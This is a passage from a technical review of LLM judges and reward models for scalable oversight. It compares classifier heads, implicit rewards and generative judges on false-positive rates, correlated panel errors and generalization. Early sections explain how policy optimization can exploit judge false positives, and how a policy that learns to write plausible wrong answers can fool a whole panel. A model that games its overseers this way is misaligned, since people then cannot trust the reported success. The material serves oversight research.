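The ceiling follows because FPR cannot exceed 1 and FNR cannot fall below 0. For example, a policy with an accuracy of 0.2 gets 200 of 1,000 answers right. A judge with an FPR of 0.9 and an FNR of 0.05 accepts 190 of these and 720 of the 800 wrong ones. The pass rate is 0.91, so the gap is 0.71, close to the ceiling of 0.8. The next table applies the same judge to more accurate policies.

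| Policy's accuracy | Pass rate | Gap | Ceiling | Accepted answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 90% |

This judge is almost useless at every level, since an answer it accepts is barely more likely to be correct than any other. The gap is still small for the accurate policy, because that policy gives few wrong answers for the judge to accept. A small gap is therefore poor evidence that a judge is good. The gap can even be zero when false positives and false negatives cancel, as they do when the policy's accuracy is 0.5 and the judge's FPR and FNR are both 0.3.

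The formula is simple arithmetic and applies equally to a head with a threshold, an implicit reward with a threshold or a generative judge. Zhou describes the bound as falsifiable, but it must hold if accuracy is measured on the same answers that the judge scores. The testable claim is that optimization raises the FPR while accuracy stays about the same. If so, the accuracy before training indicates how large the gap could become. The gap can be largest on problems where the policy is usually wrong, which include the hardest problems, where people most need help with oversight.

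### A judge that commits to its own answer first

Zhou attributes high false-positive rates to how judges are shown the answer. A judge that sees a candidate answer and scores it may be measuring how plausible it looks. Alternatively, the judge can solve the problem independently, write down its own answer, and accept the candidate only if the two match exactly.

Such a judge accepts a wrong answer only when it has arrived at the same wrong answer itself. That requires the judge to be wrong, so

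$$\text{FPR} \le 1 - \text{solving accuracy}$$

The bound depends on the judge's solving accuracy on problems where the policy's answer is wrong. These are probably harder than average, so using the judge's overall accuracy could make the bound look better than it is. If the judge solves 93% of these problems, its FPR is at most 0.07. For a policy with an accuracy of 0.2, the gap is then at most 0.8 × 0.07 = 0.056, compared with 0.71 in the example above. The FPR will be lower still if the judge and the policy tend to make different mistakes.

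The bound can also be used to test a judge that supposedly solves each problem before looking at the candidate. If its FPR is above $1 - \text{solving accuracy}$, its answers cannot be independent of the candidate. Zhou calls this dependence *anchoring* and shows that if the FPR exceeds the bound by $\Delta$, the judge's own answer carries at least $2\Delta^2$ nats of information about the candidate (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Zhou told one judge to recompute the answer before scoring, and its FPR was 0.719, compared with a bound of 0.07. The excess of 0.649 corresponds to at least 1.2 bits, provided that the judge accepts by comparing answers.

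If the judge answers before it sees the candidate, the candidate cannot influence its answer, as the bound requires. If the judge sees the candidate from the start, writing its own answer first may reduce anchoring, but the candidate may still influence that answer, and then the bound does not hold. Classifier heads and implicit rewards don't produce answers, so only generative judges can be protected this way.

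This condition is hard to meet in scalable oversight. A judge that solves only 10% of the problems could have an FPR of up to 0.9. It would also reject every correct answer it did not find itself, which might be most of them. The method therefore protects best on problems the judge could have solved, and provides little protection when the policy is much more capable than the judge. It also needs answers that a program can match exactly, such as numbers, which excludes essays, research plans and most proofs.

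### Why a panel of judges can share one blind spot

Several judges can catch one another's mistakes if their errors are independent. For example, if three such judges each accept half of all wrong answers, all three accept only one wrong answer in eight. Zhou considers the case where judges respond to the same signal, such as how plausible an answer looks.

Let $s$ be the strength of that signal, and let $q_i(s)$ be the probability that judge $i$ accepts a wrong answer with that strength. Assume that every $q_i$ rises with $s$ or stays level, and that the judges' remaining errors are independent once $s$ is known. For a panel that accepts only when all its members do,

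$$\text{FPR}_{\text{panel}} = \mathbb{E}_s\Big[\prod_i q_i(s)\Big] \;\ge\; \prod_i \text{FPR}_i$$

Suppose half of the wrong answers look plausible, and each judge accepts these with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1. Each judge still has an FPR of 0.5, but the panel accepts 36.5% of wrong answers instead of 12.5%. If the policy learns to write only plausible wrong answers, the panel accepts 73% of them.

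Changing the voting rule does not remove the problem. Zhou's Proposition 2 covers every rule under which an extra vote to accept can never turn acceptance into rejection, including majority voting. When $s$ rises, each judge becomes at least as likely to accept, so the panel does too. If every judge is nearly certain to accept a wrong answer, so is the panel. A panel can still help when the judges are less certain. If each judge accepts a plausible wrong answer with probability 0.9, ten judges who must all agree would accept only 35% of such answers, though they would probably also reject more correct ones. This protection disappears as the policy approaches answers that fool every judge, and at a probability of 0.99 the panel would already accept 90%.

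How far real judges share a signal is an empirical question. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine judges. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,\bar\phi} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. At the same average correlation, any number of judges would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6 independent votes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent votes, and that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors.

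These measurements support the assumption that judges share much of their error, but they don't establish that a single signal accounts for all of it, since both panels contained more than one independent vote. Zhou's argument also implies that adding a judge whose verdict has a different basis would help. If a panel must be unanimous to accept an answer, its FPR cannot exceed that of the member with the lowest FPR. Adding one judge that solves the problems independently and has an FPR of 0.07 would therefore keep the panel's FPR at or below 0.07, however often the other judges accept plausible wrong answers.

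## Accuracy tests of implicit rewards against classifier heads

The mathematics implies that an implicit reward should generalize worse than a classifier head to new wording, but it doesn't imply this for new subjects. Several experiments have compared the two directly.

In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, an early comparison of implicit rewards and classifier heads, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained both kinds of judge from three chat-tuned models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. They trained each judge on one preference dataset, then tested how well it ranked held-out pairs from that dataset and pairs from five others, which covered chat, instruction following and summarization. The classifier head was more accurate in 52% of the experiments on held-out pairs and in more than 90% of those on the other datasets. The implicit reward's accuracy dropped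 modestly, by 3% on average and 7% at most, across five settings with distribution shift.

Lin and colleagues also changed prompts and answers separately. In one test, the judges were trained on summaries of Reddit posts and then ranked summaries of news articles. In the other, the prompts came from the same source as in training, but two versions of Llama-3-8B wrote the answers and GPT-4 picked the better of each pair. Classifier heads did better than implicit rewards in both tests. Neither test isolates the effect of wording, since a different model's answers also differ in content, and the second measures only agreement with GPT-4.

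The gap also affected policies trained on the judges' labels. Lin and colleagues used each judge to label fresh answers for two further rounds of DPO. After a correction for length, the policy trained on the head's labels won 13.9% of comparisons against GPT-4, compared with 11.1% for the policy trained on the implicit reward's labels.

### Recognizing routes without finding them

Razin and colleagues looked for the cause of the gap. Their Hamiltonian-cycle experiment provides evidence that the need to generate answers doesn't cause it. Each prompt describes a graph of ten points, and only the preferred answer lists them in an order that forms a valid round trip. After training on 1,000 such examples, judges built on Pythia-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, ranked pairs of answers for 200 new graphs.

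The implicit reward reached an accuracy of 0.993, slightly above the classifier head's 0.980, even though its underlying language model found no correct routes when given one attempt per graph. Other graph sizes and densities gave similar results. However, the task suits an implicit reward because every answer is an ordering of the same ten numbers, and new graphs add no new vocabulary.

### Why accuracy can fall far below chance

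A second experiment changes only the vocabulary. The prompts ask whether the model agrees with a statement, and the preferred answer always agrees. Razin and colleagues wrote the answers by hand:

| | Preferred | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Training | "A truthful reply is yes" | "Considering the statement, I say no" |
| Training | "In my view, the answer is sure" | "My judgement: never" |
| Paraphrased test | "My response would be certainly" | "I lean toward not really" |
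| Paraphrased test | "My response would be absolutely" | "I lean toward nope" |

Classifier heads and implicit rewards both ranked every pair correctly in the original wording, on training and new prompts alike. On the paraphrases, heads had an accuracy of 1.0, while implicit rewards scored 0.022 on the training prompts and 0.019 on new ones, averaged over four language models.

A judge that had learned nothing about the new wording would score about 0.5. An accuracy of 0.02 means that the judge consistently prefers the wrong response, so reversing every verdict would make it 98% accurate. The competition between synonyms in the "yes" and "sure" example can produce this backwards preference.

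The choice of words probably made this worse. Both good paraphrases begin with "My", as do two of the four rejected training answers, so training would have lowered the implicit reward for that opening. No training answer begins with "I". With so few paraphrases, this coincidence affects nearly every test pair and pushes accuracy towards zero. The experiment shows that an implicit reward can reverse its ranking when only the words change, but not how often this happens with ordinary text.

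### The main comparison

Razin and colleagues compared the accuracy of implicit rewards and classifier heads using six chat-tuned models of 1 to 8 billion parameters from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. They trained one set of judges on 2,000 pairs of general chat answers from UltraFeedback and another on 1,000 pairs of solutions to mathematics problems from RewardMATH. All the judges fitted their training data almost perfectly.

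The researchers created a token-level shift for the chat judges by having GPT-4.1 paraphrase the UltraFeedback test answers or translate them into French or Spanish. They read 40 of the paraphrases and found that 39 kept the original meaning. For the domain shift, they used RewardMATH and the mathematics and code parts of RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models. They also trained direct-verdict judges on the same data. The table gives average accuracies.

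| Training data | Test | Head | Implicit reward | Direct-verdict judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same distribution | 0.752 | 0.646 | 0.714 |
| UltraFeedback | Token-level shift | 0.665 | 0.602 | 0.666 |
| UltraFeedback | Domain shift | 0.621 | 0.720 | 0.616 |
| RewardMATH | Same distribution | 0.971 | 0.972 | 0.979 |
| RewardMATH | Token-level shift | 0.988 | 0.515 | 0.918 |
| RewardMATH | Domain shift | 0.505 | 0.517 | 0.563 |

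On paraphrased chat answers alone, heads scored 0.687 and implicit rewards 0.579. Heads scored higher for every model and training run, but they also lost accuracy when the wording changed. Direct-verdict judges behaved much more like heads than like implicit rewards, as expected from the analysis of their training.

Razin and colleagues also attribute the ten-point gap on ordinary UltraFeedback test pairs to wording, because new answers from the same source resemble the training answers in meaning but use different words. Lin and colleagues found no such gap on held-out pairs. However, they trained their implicit rewards for twice as many passes over the data as their classifier heads, and the two studies used different models and datasets, so the cause of the disagreement is unclear.

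Differences in wording may not explain all of the most striking gap in the table, 0.515 against 0.988. The "token-level shift" test for the RewardMATH judges is the mathematics part of RewardBench, which is a different dataset, not a paraphrase of the training one, so its problems and the sources of its solutions may also differ. The heads' near-perfect score is also suspicious for small models that saw only 1,000 examples, and the same heads scored only 0.604 on code. Instead of learning to check mathematics, they may have learned some regular difference between correct and incorrect solutions, such as style, that appears in both datasets.

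### The reversal when the subject changes

After training on chat, implicit rewards were ten points more accurate than classifier heads on mathematics and code (third row of the table). The common conclusion that implicit rewards generalize worse overlooks this result. The results on individual test sets show where the lead comes from.

| Domain-shift test, after training on UltraFeedback | Head | Implicit reward |
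|---|---|---|
| RewardBench mathematics | 0.513 | 0.737 |
| RewardMATH | 0.594 | 0.593 |
| RewardBench code | 0.754 | 0.830 |

Most of the implicit rewards' lead comes from one test, on which the heads scored barely above chance, and there was no difference on RewardMATH. The lead is more consistent on code, where implicit rewards also scored higher after training on RewardMATH, by 0.740 to 0.604. This lead doesn't show in the near-chance averages in the last row of the main table. On the chat tests in that row, both judges scored slightly below 0.5, with heads a little ahead.

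Each test set has 200 pairs, so a single judge's accuracy has a standard error of about three percentage points. The differences on RewardBench are much larger than that, but the two mathematics tests gave conflicting results, so they are weak evidence for a general rule about mathematics. Lin and colleagues did not test reasoning or code, so their finding that classifier heads are more accurate on other datasets does not contradict the reversal.

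The reversal matters for scalable oversight, where a judge usually has to move to a new kind of task. A developer who chose between these judges by their scores on held-out chat pairs would pick the classifier head, which is less accurate on RewardBench's mathematics and code. The tests also use different kinds of labels. UltraFeedback's come from GPT-4's ratings, so accuracy there means agreement with GPT-4, while the mathematics and code labels depend on which solution is correct.

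Razin and colleagues do not know why implicit rewards do better here, or whether they consistently do so under some conditions. They also tested two further explanations for why heads do better with new wording. The first is that an implicit reward depends on hidden states in the middle of the answer, which may be misleading, while a head reads only the final hidden state. To test this, they trained heads on the average of all the hidden states. The second is that an implicit reward subtracts the reference model's log-likelihood, so they trained a version without that term. In both tests, heads still did better with new wording, and implicit rewards still did as well or better in new domains. These tests used a single 8-billion-parameter model. Changing the learning rate or $\beta$ did not alter the pattern either.

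### Implicit rewards as scores for each step

Despite this weakness, researchers have used implicit rewards widely to score the steps of mathematical reasoning, because they need no step labels. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, train the judge only on whether each solution's final answer is correct. They then add up the log-likelihood ratios as far as token $t$:

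$$q_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})} = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\Big|\;y_{\le t}\Big]$$

The second equality means that the running total is a kind of average of the final reward over all the ways the reference model might finish the solution. Suppose the trained model assigns the text so far twice the probability that the reference model does, and there are two possible endings. The reference model gives each ending a probability of 0.5, and the trained model gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The ratios of the trained model's probability to the reference model's for the complete solutions are then $2 \times 1.6 = 3.2$ and $2 \times 0.4 = 0.8$. Their average under the reference model is 2, the same as the ratio for the unfinished text. The reward for a step is the change in $q_t$ from the start of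 the step to its end.

Math-Shepherd, the main alternative, gets its step labels by restarting the policy from every step. With ten steps and eight restarts per step, that takes 80 extra solutions per problem. Yuan and colleagues calculate that Math-Shepherd needs about 39 times as much computation for data collection and training as their method with a cross-entropy loss, and at least 40 times as much as their method with DPO.

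Each judge picked the best of 4, 16 or 64 solutions from three different policies. The DPO-trained implicit reward picked a correct solution 50.4% of the time on average, against 47.8% for the paper's own Math-Shepherd judge, which learned from the same solutions. The two judges differ in both their labels and the form of their score, so the comparison does not show which difference helped. An implicit reward trained with another loss, KTO, scored 45.7%, about the same as the original language model's likelihood, which scored 45.8% without any training as a judge. The DPO judge's own accuracy at solving problems fell from 45.2% to 25.8%, so skill at judging again did not track skill at generating.

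### Training a reasoning model on step rewards

A single reward for the final answer of a long solution gives little information about which steps were good. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduces PRIME, a method that adds implicit rewards for every token. In each round, the policy writes four solutions to each problem, and a program checks them against known answers or runs tests. The judge that gives the token rewards trains on those results, and PRIME adds its rewards to the outcome reward when updating the policy.

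After 240 updates, the policy averaged 41.0% on seven mathematics and coding benchmarks, compared with 36.9% for a policy trained on outcomes alone. It reached the same training reward in 40% as many updates. The judge can keep learning from the policy's latest solutions without new step labels, which is part of its appeal. When Cui and colleagues froze the judge, its accuracy fell as the policy changed.

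The experiment did not include a head trained and updated in the same way as the implicit reward, so these results do not show that an implicit reward is a better step judge than a head. They also depend on having correct answers throughout training, which may be unavailable in scalable oversight. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, ran PRIME on four other models and found that the benefit varied. It beat reinforcement learning from outcomes by less than one point on two Qwen models and did slightly worse on two Llama models.

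### Attempts at repair

Gao and colleagues trace the problem to a mismatch between training and use. Training constrains only the total for a complete solution, but the step scores depend on how that total is divided among the steps. In the notebook example, answer A had a gain of 8, divided into 3, 6 and −1 over three steps. A judge that divided it into −1, 6 and 3 would have the same loss on that answer but would give the lowest score to the first step instead of the third. If training covered every possible solution, the totals would determine the division, but in practice it covers a handful per problem.

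To fix this, they train the running total directly. They divide it by the number of tokens so far, and train the judge to make the result high at every point of a solution that ended correctly and low at every point of one that ended wrongly. The result at each point then reflects how solutions that pass through it tend to turn out, so this training does not label every step of a failed solution as an error.

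ProcessBench tests whether a judge can find the first error in a solution or recognize that there is none. The table gives the judges' average F1 scores out of 100. Q-RM is an explicit reward model that also scores individual tokens.

| Base model | Standard implicit step reward | Gao and colleagues' version | Q-RM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 25.4 | 39.1 | 38.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.2 | 45.6 | 45.3 |
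| Llama-3.2-1B | 27.9 | 34.0 | 27.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.0 | 38.3 | 37.7 |

The repair removes the deficit against the explicit model, with the smallest gain on the largest model, but it is less clear whether it removes the sensitivity to wording. The training solutions had a fixed structure, with tags such as ASSESS and VERIFY, and ProcessBench's solutions do not, so the format was new to the judge. But ProcessBench's solutions also came from other models. Razin and colleagues reworded chat answers while keeping their content fixed, but Gao and colleagues did not do the same with reasoning. The repaired score still depends on the probability of each exact token, which was the original cause of the weakness.

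Token rewards are also weak evidence about correctness. Gao and colleagues cut solutions off at random points, tried the five most likely next tokens and let the policy finish each version. The change in score from adding a token had a correlation of only 0.02 with whether that version ended correctly. The low correlation is partly unavoidable, because one token seldom decides the outcome of a long solution. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) likewise describes token-level implicit rewards as noisy and poor at generalizing, and uses rewards for whole conversation turns instead. Summing token rewards over a turn may reduce noise, but a paraphrase can still score differently from the original.

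Meanwhile, heads may be losing their main disadvantage. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, train a head to score steps using only final-answer labels. The head estimates the probability $p_t$ that the solution contains an error by step $t$, and training compares a weighted average of these estimates with the outcome:

$$\hat p = \sum_t w_t\,p_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{p_t/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{p_j/\alpha}}$$

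Steps that look wrong get more weight. For estimates of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 with $\alpha = 0.5$, the weighted average is 0.67, compared with a plain average of 0.37. Taking the maximum failed because the head learned to give useful estimates only at the last step. The weighted version outperformed the best earlier step judges trained on outcomes alone, both at locating errors and at choosing among solutions. Developers therefore no longer need an implicit reward to get step scores without step labels.

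## Accuracy tests of classifier heads against generative judges

When a generative judge is more accurate than a classifier head, the reason may be that it sees both answers at once, learned from written rationales or uses far more computation per verdict. The most informative experiments train both kinds of judge from the same language model (the *backbone*) on the same preference pairs, then test them on data from another source.

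### The first claim that generative judges generalize better

In *Generative Reward Models*, Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) made an early version of the claim that generative judges generalize better than classifier heads. They trained judges from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 61,000 pairs of chat answers from UltraFeedback. On held-out UltraFeedback pairs, the classifier head and the best generative judges were about equally accurate, at 73–74%. On data from other sources, the generative judges were more accurate by 10–45%.

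The reasoning judge wrote analyses of the training pairs, and DPO then made those with the right verdict more likely and those with the wrong verdict less likely. This judge scored 73.9% on held-out UltraFeedback pairs. A version trained only to imitate the analyses with the right verdict scored 67.4%, about the same as the model before training. No larger model wrote the analyses, so the advantage on unseen data cannot come from a larger model's expertise.

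Extra computation might explain part of the difference, since each generative score uses a majority vote over 32 samples. Before any judge training, the model scored 60.6% on RewardBench when it answered immediately and 75.2% when it reasoned first and a majority vote decided the answer.

On unseen data, the trained generative judge beat the prompted model by only 2–6%. If it also beat the classifier head by at least 10%, the prompted model was already better than the head. Most of the judge's accuracy on unseen data therefore seems to come from the language model's general training. Preference training helped more on familiar data, where it added 9–31%.

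### Reading both answers at once

In *GRAM*, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) compared a classifier head with a basic generative judge, using neither rationales nor voting. The judge is a direct-verdict judge that compares two answers in one prompt. They trained both on the same pairs, up to 400,000 of them, from Unified-Feedback, a general preference dataset. They tested both on 1,000 held-out pairs from that dataset, about 3,000 pairs from RewardBench, and HHH-Alignment, which covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The table gives accuracies in percent.

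| Backbone | Judge | Unified-Feedback | RewardBench | HHH-Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Head | 69.3 | 74.1 | 76.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Head, also trained to predict text | 72.7 | 77.4 | 79.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Direct-verdict judge | 66.8 | 80.0 | 80.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Head | 68.3 | 72.8 | 76.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Head, also trained to predict text | 65.6 | 71.2 | 72.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Direct-verdict judge | 65.3 | 78.8 | 77.2 |

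The plain head is 2.5 to 3 points more accurate on familiar data, while the direct-verdict judge is about 6 points more accurate on RewardBench. An accuracy measured on 1,000 pairs has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the head's lead is less certain, though it appears at both model sizes. At 8 billion parameters, the generative judge leads in all four parts of RewardBench, by 4.7 points on safety and 7.9 on chat.

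Wang and colleagues suggest that the head overfits because its training signal is so direct, while the generative judge has a harder task that forces it to learn something more general. The loss function itself cannot be the reason. If $Z_A$ and $Z_B$ are the model's raw scores for the two verdict tokens, and all the probability is on those tokens, the loss when A is better is

$$-\log P(\text{A}) = -\log \frac{e^{Z_A}}{e^{Z_A}+e^{Z_B}} = -\log\sigma(Z_A - Z_B)$$

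This is the Bradley-Terry loss, but the head and the direct-verdict judge compute the two scores differently. The head computes them in separate readings, one per answer, while the judge computes both after a single reading in which it can compare the answers. The judge also keeps the output layer from pretraining, whereas the head starts with a new one.

Reading the answers side by side may matter most. Razin and colleagues' direct-verdict judges, which graded one answer at a time, were no better than classifier heads on mathematics and code after training on chat. However, those judges had only 2,000 training pairs, so the amount of data could also explain the different result.

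As the second row of the table shows, continuing to train the network to predict text closed more than half of the RewardBench gap for the 8-billion-parameter model. The same change made the smaller head worse, so it does not reliably help.

GRAM adds a stage before preference training, in which the model learns to write pairs of answers without labels showing which is better. It also uses label smoothing, which changes the loss for a pair to $-\log\sigma(Z_A-Z_B)+\epsilon(Z_A-Z_B)$. With $\epsilon=0.1$, this loss is lowest when the judge is 90% confident, so training discourages greater confidence. With the larger backbone, the full method reached 85.1% on RewardBench and smoothing alone reached 80.7%, so the unlabelled stage probably contributed most of the gain.

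GRAM's unlabelled training stage is interesting for scalable oversight because unlabelled answers are usually available even when nobody can grade them. In a summarization test where every judge had 5,000 labelled pairs, GRAM scored 74.7% when its unlabelled data consisted of summaries and 67.4% when it contained none. A reward model without the unlabelled stage scored 56.5%. The test did not measure how GRAM would perform without any labels from the new domain.

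*RRC* likewise reports that a generative judge ranked answers better than a classifier head with the same 3-billion-parameter backbone and the same labelled pairs. However, the dataset also contained human-written rationales, which only the generative judge could use. Most of its advantage disappeared when the judges' scores were used to train a policy.

### Experiments in which the head wins

In *Think-J*, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) report results that are less favourable to ordinary generative judges. They trained several kinds of judge, using two backbones and two preference datasets (HH-RLHF and HelpSteer2), and tested them all on RewardBench. One reasoning judge learned to imitate correct analyses. Think-J also learned from right and wrong verdicts, through either DPO or reinforcement learning.

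| Backbone and training data | Head | Direct-verdict judge | Reasoning judge, imitation only | Think-J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, HH-RLHF | 79.7 | 72.2 | 72.2 | 81.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, HelpSteer2 | 83.9 | 54.6 | 74.8 | 84.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HH-RLHF | 79.0 | 77.0 | 79.7 | 82.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HelpSteer2 | 77.3 | 83.5 | 79.8 | 85.3 |

With Llama, the head beat both ordinary generative judges by at least seven points. With Qwen, the head ranked in the middle on one dataset and last on the other. The model trained to give direct verdicts scored 54.6, well below the 68.8 it scored with only a prompt, so that training run probably failed for reasons unrelated to the general merits of direct verdicts.

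Think-J was the most accurate judge in all four settings, but its lead over the head ranged from 0.2 to 8 points. Its published figure for each setting is the better result from two training methods, which favours it slightly. Think-J was first trained on 707 analyses written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. This step alone brought Qwen to 80.0%, above both Qwen heads, so learning from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning could account for much of Think-J's lead over them.

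Heads that read a written critique before scoring did not share this advantage. Huang and colleagues tested two such designs, and neither consistently improved on a plain head. Adding a critique therefore does not always help, even when a strong model writes it.

The ranking of classifier heads and generative judges can reverse when the backbone changes, so a result from one backbone is weak evidence about heads in general. On the mathematics and code part of RewardBench, after training on HelpSteer2, the head scored 91.8% and Think-J 77.8% with Llama. With Qwen, the head scored 61.4% and Think-J 80.4%. Both backbones used the same training pairs and test.

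### Predicting whether a solution will succeed

Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, measured how the gap changes as the data become less familiar. They tested *critics*, which read an unfinished solution and estimate how likely the policy, the model writing it, is to finish it correctly. Unlike a judge's score, a critic's correct value depends on the policy. The same correct first step should get a high value if a strong policy will continue from it and a low value if a weak one will.

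One critic outputs a number through a head. The other writes an analysis and then gives a whole number from 0 to 10, which the researchers divide by 10. The researchers estimate the true value of each unfinished solution by restarting the policy from it. The table gives the critics' mean squared errors after training on DeepScaleR, a collection of mathematics problems.

| Test | Distance from training data | Head critic | Generative critic | Reduction |
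|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | None | 0.0666 | 0.0531 | 20.3% |
| MATH500, easier mathematics | Mild | 0.1311 | 0.0796 | 39.3% |
| AIME24, harder mathematics | Moderate | 0.0524 | 0.0249 | 52.5% |
| GPQA, science questions | High | 0.0583 | 0.0300 | 48.5% |

The generative critic's relative advantage is larger on every unfamiliar test than on the familiar one, although it does not keep growing up to the most distant test. The largest absolute reduction in error is on MATH500. Both critics have fairly small errors on AIME24, probably because the policy fails most of those problems, so a low guess is usually close. Taking square roots gives a typical error on AIME24 of 23 percentage points for the head critic and 16 for the generative critic.

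The generative critic was also better at picking the best of eight candidate next steps. It did so 33% of the time, compared with 20% for the head critic and 12.5% for a random choice. On six mathematics tests, policies trained with the generative critic averaged 51.9%, and those trained with the head critic averaged 50.4%.

Shan and colleagues attribute the difference to how many steps each critic can compute in sequence. A head must answer in one pass through a fixed number of layers. If a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true, a head cannot compute some value functions this way, however many parameters each layer has. A generative critic can perform more steps in sequence by writing intermediate text. The theory concerns specially constructed problems, but the experiments fit it. Head critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters all had similar average errors, though the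 errors varied sharply between ten training runs. Generative critics improved with size and varied less between runs.

The argument should apply to judges too, since checking a long proof may take more sequential steps than one pass allows. The critics also differ in ways that seem less important. GPT-5 wrote the generative critic's first training examples, but reinforcement learning alone was enough to improve its accuracy. The generative critic also saw the policy's size and recent success rate in its prompt, but leaving them out raised its error only from 0.051 to 0.058. GPT-5, given that information but not trained as a critic, had an error of 0.129.

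### How judges age

A judge in regular use has to grade answers from newer models as well as answers to new questions. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* with nine open models. Four older or smaller models solved 17–26% of a set of olympiad-style problems, and five stronger ones solved 42–50%. The researchers trained reasoning judges on answers from one group and tested them on answers from either group.

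Each pair contained a right and a wrong answer from the same model, so a judge could not succeed by recognizing the better model. A verdict counted as correct only if the judge chose the right answer in both orders of presentation. The table gives the changes in accuracy across three backbones and three training methods.

| Comparison | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Judge trained on weak models' answers: strong answers instead of weak ones | −6.2 to −0.9 |
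| On strong answers: judge trained on strong answers instead of weak ones | +0.3 to +7.6 |
| On weak answers: judge trained on strong answers instead of weak ones | −3.3 to +2.1 |
| New questions instead of training questions, with new answers in both cases | −10.2 to +0.6 |

Every judge trained on weak models' answers lost accuracy on stronger models' answers. In eight of nine cases, judges trained on strong models' answers were more accurate on those than on weak models' answers, so the loss cannot be due only to strong answers being harder to judge. Retraining helped every judge, with little loss of accuracy on older answers. A second round of training on new answers reduced the accuracy loss from 5.5 points to 2.9 for one judge and from 3.2 to 0.8 for another.

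Accuracy fell most on new questions, and the largest judge had the biggest drop. A judge may remember the right answer to a training question and compare candidate answers with it, which it can't do for a new question. If so, tests that reuse training questions would overstate how well a judge can oversee work on unsolved problems.

A judge that writes out its reasoning can still become outdated. Singh and colleagues did not test classifier heads, so their results do not show whether heads become outdated faster.

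### Changing the wording

*Reward Auditor* introduces a test that keeps the task the same and changes its presentation. Five kinds of change affect the prompt, such as typing errors or an irrelevant web link. Another five affect the answers, such as synonyms, extra length or translation. The test compares a judge's confidence in the better answer before and after each change, and reports an effect size:

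$$\hat e = \frac{\text{average drop in confidence}}{\text{standard deviation of the drops}}$$

If confidence falls by 4 percentage points on average and the individual drops have a standard deviation of 10 points, the effect size is 0.4. The audit covered 26 published judges on chat questions. The table groups the judges by type and gives average effect sizes for the two most damaging changes.

| Type | Judges | With no significant drop | Synonyms | Translation |
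|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier head | 21 | 3 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| Implicit reward (DPO) | 2 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| Generative, prompted only | 3 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

Heads lost more confidence on average, but model size complicates the comparison. The four judges with no significant drop all have at least 13 billion parameters. Two of the three generative judges have 70 billion or more, while most of the heads have about 8 billion.

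One pair of judges shares a backbone. Qwen3-8B, used as a generative judge with only a prompt, had effect sizes of 0.11 for synonyms and 0.14 for translation. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a classifier head built on that model, had effect sizes of 0.35 and 0.44. The prompted judge had significant drops for five of the ten kinds of change, compared with two for the head, but none of the prompted judge's drops exceeded 0.21.

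These are drops in confidence, which can occur without changing a judge's verdict. A judge's confidence also can't fall far if it was low to begin with. The results still qualify the earlier finding that heads handle paraphrases better than implicit rewards do, since confidence fell significantly for 17 of the 21 heads when only synonyms changed. The drops were much smaller in mathematics and code than in chat and safety, where correctness is less clear-cut.

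### Searching for disagreements

Fixed test sets may miss the cases that separate two good judges. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, search for such cases directly. They rescale every judge's scores to run from 0 to 1, then look for pairs of answers on which two judges differ most:

$$\Big|\big[s_1(q,a)-s_1(q,b)\big]-\big[s_2(q,a)-s_2(q,b)\big]\Big|$$

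Luo and colleagues compared ten classifier heads on answers to 1,000 prompts, which they had rewritten in case the originals were in the heads' training data. If one head preferred answer $a$ by 0.6 and another preferred $b$ by 0.3, their disagreement was 0.9. The researchers took the ten largest disagreements for each pair of heads, 450 cases in all, and had Claude Sonnet 4 decide them as the gold-standard judge.

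Claude agreed with Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B in 91.6% of its most extreme disagreements with the other nine judges. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, from a newer family of heads trained on a much larger preference collection, came last with 24.9%, although it ranks far higher on RewardBench 2. The percentages cover only disagreements, so the low figure does not mean that the newer head misjudges three quarters of ordinary pairs. Claude can agree with only one judge in each disagreement, so the average over all ten is necessarily close to 50%.

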